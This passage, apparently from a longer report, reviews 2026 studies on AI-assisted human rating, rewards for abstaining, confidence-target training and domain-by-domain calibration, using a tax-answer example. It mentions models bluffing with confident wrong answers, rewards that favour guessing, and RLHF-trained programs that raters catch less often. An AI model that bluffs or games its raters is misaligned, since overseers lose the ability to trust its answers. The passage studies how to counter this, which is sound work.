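In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistance in six domains, with 416 raters and 3,957 questions. In one condition, raters saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. In another, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. The table shows how often the majority of three raters was right.

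| Questions | No assistance | Possible answers | Task split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Those the assisting model got wrong | 37% (Sonnet), 36% (Gemini) | 21% | 22% |
| Unsafe plans by AI agents | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

The overall averages hardly changed, but both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a test of bias and fairness. Showing possible answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a test of factual accuracy, where the assistant had no search engine, and by 6.2 points on a test of lies by AI models. Spending more time on a question did not consistently make raters more accurate.

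The row about the model's own errors matters most for training. Assisted raters corrected far fewer of the assistant's mistakes, even when splitting the task raised their overall accuracy. If a developer used a similar model to help rate tax answers, raters might approve the errors that both models tend to make. These comparisons are observational, and the two methods used different models, so the figures don't isolate the effect of either method.

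Asking raters to commit to a judgement before they see any advice may help them stay independent. In *EduPanel*, experts seldom changed their own ratings after reviewing AI grades, revising 17% when the AI's grade was correct and 21% when the researchers had planted an error in it. The advice did little to mislead them or to improve their ratings.

Shi and colleagues also tried to choose between human and AI verdicts by confidence, as Jain and colleagues had done, but across 260 combinations of datasets and methods, this averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Uneven calibration in the AI raters was probably one obstacle. Adjusting their confidence lowered the overall expected calibration error (ECE), but the ECE within individual datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. A developer who sends people only the answers with low AI confidence needs a rater whose confidence levels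 correspond to the same accuracy in every domain.

More checking helps little when raters cannot observe what matters, such as an agent's motives. Varied alignment data, such as the advice that improved Claude's conduct, may help more in those cases.

### Rewards for "I don't know"

Better raters catch more bluffs, but training also needs to reward a model for abstaining. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a set of questions, about 30% of which had no definite answer. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were as follows:

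- On a question with an answer, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1.
- On a question without one, "I don't know" earned 0.3, or 1 if the model also identified what was missing. Anything else earned 0.

The penalty for a needless "I don't know" prevents the model from abstaining on everything. Liang and colleagues varied its size.

| Model | Answerable questions: right | Answerable questions: "I don't know" | Unanswerable questions: "I don't know" |
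|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 19% | 9% |
| Trained with no penalty | 46% | 36% | 82% |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.5 | 57% | 23% | 64% |
| Trained with a penalty of 1 | 57% | 20% | 68% |

With the full penalty, the model abstained far more often on unanswerable questions and only slightly more often on answerable ones. It also identified what was missing in 55% of unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%.

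However, this reward doesn't teach a model to admit ignorance. If a tax question has an answer that the model doesn't know, a wild guess earns at least 0, while "I don't know" earns −1. The reward encourages the freelancer's chatbot to notice that she forgot to state her income, but not to admit that it doesn't know the rule.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and the same reward for "I don't know" on every question. With that reward at 0.3, a model does best to answer only when it is at least 65% sure. On medical exam questions, this made a 2-billion-parameter model abstain every time. A 4-billion-parameter model abstained on 41% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 27% to 10%, but its right answers also fell from 65% to 48%. The same reward had a much stronger effect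 on the smaller model because that model had been right only about 47% of the time before training, compared with about 67% for the larger one.

A reward for abstention can also have no effect. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller model almost never said "I don't know" to open-ended mathematics problems, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it abstained on 7% of the medical questions but on none of the mathematics problems. A developer would need to test such a reward in each domain, even with a perfect answer key.

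### Confidence targets

A fixed reward also suits only one level of risk. The freelancer may want a best guess about a small deduction but near certainty about a large one. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained models to answer only when their chance of being right exceeds a target t given in the prompt, such as 0.9. They used the scheme Kalai and colleagues proposed, which gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one, or 9 points when t is 0.9.

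An earlier attempt with the same reward produced a model that did not follow the target. He et al. traced the failure to the way GRPO divides advantages by the spread of rewards. This division can hide the size of the penalty, as it did in experiments by Che et al.

He and colleagues left out this division. They multiplied all rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ to keep the largest penalties from dominating training, and raised b from 0 to 1 as training went on. At a target of 0.9, rewards of 1 and −9 therefore shrank to 0.1 and −0.9 by the end. The rewards changed during training, as in the "generous, then cut" schedule, but the break-even point between answering and abstaining stayed the same.

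A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at a target of 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 0.9 target.

The table compares it with a model that received ordinary RLVR. Both models trained on mathematics problems and HotpotQA. The shortfall is how far accuracy on answered questions fell below the target, averaged over targets from 0 to 0.9.

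| Test | Accuracy when answering everything | Shortfall, ordinary RLVR | Shortfall, confidence targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 71% | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 20% | 0.258 | 0.090 |
| HotpotQA | 68% | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36% | 0.175 | 0.157 |
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 5% | 0.389 | 0.381 |

Difficulty alone does not explain where the training worked. The model's shortfall fell by about two-thirds on AIME but by only a tenth on GPQA, which was outside the training domains, even though the model was right less often on AIME. On obscure facts, its score for answering and abstaining improved considerably but its accuracy on the questions it answered barely improved, so it had apparently learned to decline more of these questions without learning which ones it knew.

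### Correcting confidence domain by domain

A developer can also correct the confidence figures after training. Multicalibration does this for many groups of answers at once. Fedorova and colleagues use a procedure that finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest squared gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, weighted by the share of answers affected. It replaces the stated confidence there with the observed accuracy, then repeats until every group is within the tolerance. If a predictor gives 90% confidence to 200 tax answers and 120 of them are right, the procedure changes that 90% to 60%.

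The table compares a single correction for all topics with separate corrections by topic on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. The corrections were applied to a predictor of whether Qwen3-8B's answers were right. Errors are squared gaps between confidence and accuracy.

| Correction | Average error across topics | Error in the worst topic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.274 | 0.748 |
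| One correction for all topics | 0.041 | 0.436 |
| Corrections by topic | 0.009 | 0.090 |

The single correction looked successful on average but left a typical gap of about 66 points on the worst topic. Correcting each topic separately reduced that gap to about 30 points.

The corrections can make confidence estimates less accurate in domains that weren't used to fit them. Qwen3-8B answered 83% of questions correctly in MMLU but only 21% in PopQA. When Fedorova and colleagues fitted topic corrections on PopQA and applied them to MMLU, the Brier score worsened from 0.233 to 0.432. Corrections based on how the model had reasoned, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, transferred better, but their score of 0.240 was still slightly worse than with no correction.

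Multicalibration therefore needs correctly labelled answers from each domain, which a poorly checked domain lacks. If raters catch only 30% of errors, they will accept 176 of the 200 tax answers, and the procedure will lower the confidence from 90% to 88% instead of to the true accuracy of 60%. More labels from the same raters would make the 88% estimate more precise but no closer to 60%.

A small sample with careful labels could give a more accurate estimate. If the true accuracy at one confidence level is 60%, an estimate from 100 carefully checked answers would typically be off by about 5 points, compared with 28 points for the careless labels. A developer who can't afford experts for all the training ratings in tax law might still afford them for a sample of this size. Fedorova and colleagues cautiously suggest an AI judge as another source of labels, but developers would also need to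 measure its detection rate in each domain.

### Reporting calibration and detection by domain

A model's average calibration can hide differences between domains, just as the averages in Shi and colleagues' study hid large gains and losses from assistance. Suppose 90% of a model's questions concern arithmetic and 10% concern tax law.

| Domain | Accuracy | Average confidence | Share of errors raters catch |
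|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92% | 93% | 90% |
| Tax law | 60% | 88% | 30% |
| Both | 89% | 92% | 69% |

A developer who published only the last row would report overconfidence of about 4 points and reasonably careful raters. The separate rows show overconfidence of 28 points in tax law and a likely reason for it. A fuller report would give each domain's ECE, AUROC, abstention rate and number of answers tested. The people judging those answers should check more carefully than the raters who supplied the training data.

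The developer could estimate raters' detection and false-rejection rates by mixing answers known to be right or wrong into their ordinary work. With 100 wrong answers per domain, the estimated detection rate would usually be within 10 percentage points of the true one. The developer could then use both rates to decide where to spend the next part of the budget and to make rough corrections to confidence figures learned from faulty verdicts.

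The known errors should resemble the model's current mistakes. Raters in Wen and colleagues' study caught far fewer wrong programs after RLHF than before, so a detection rate measured before training would have been far too high for the finished model.
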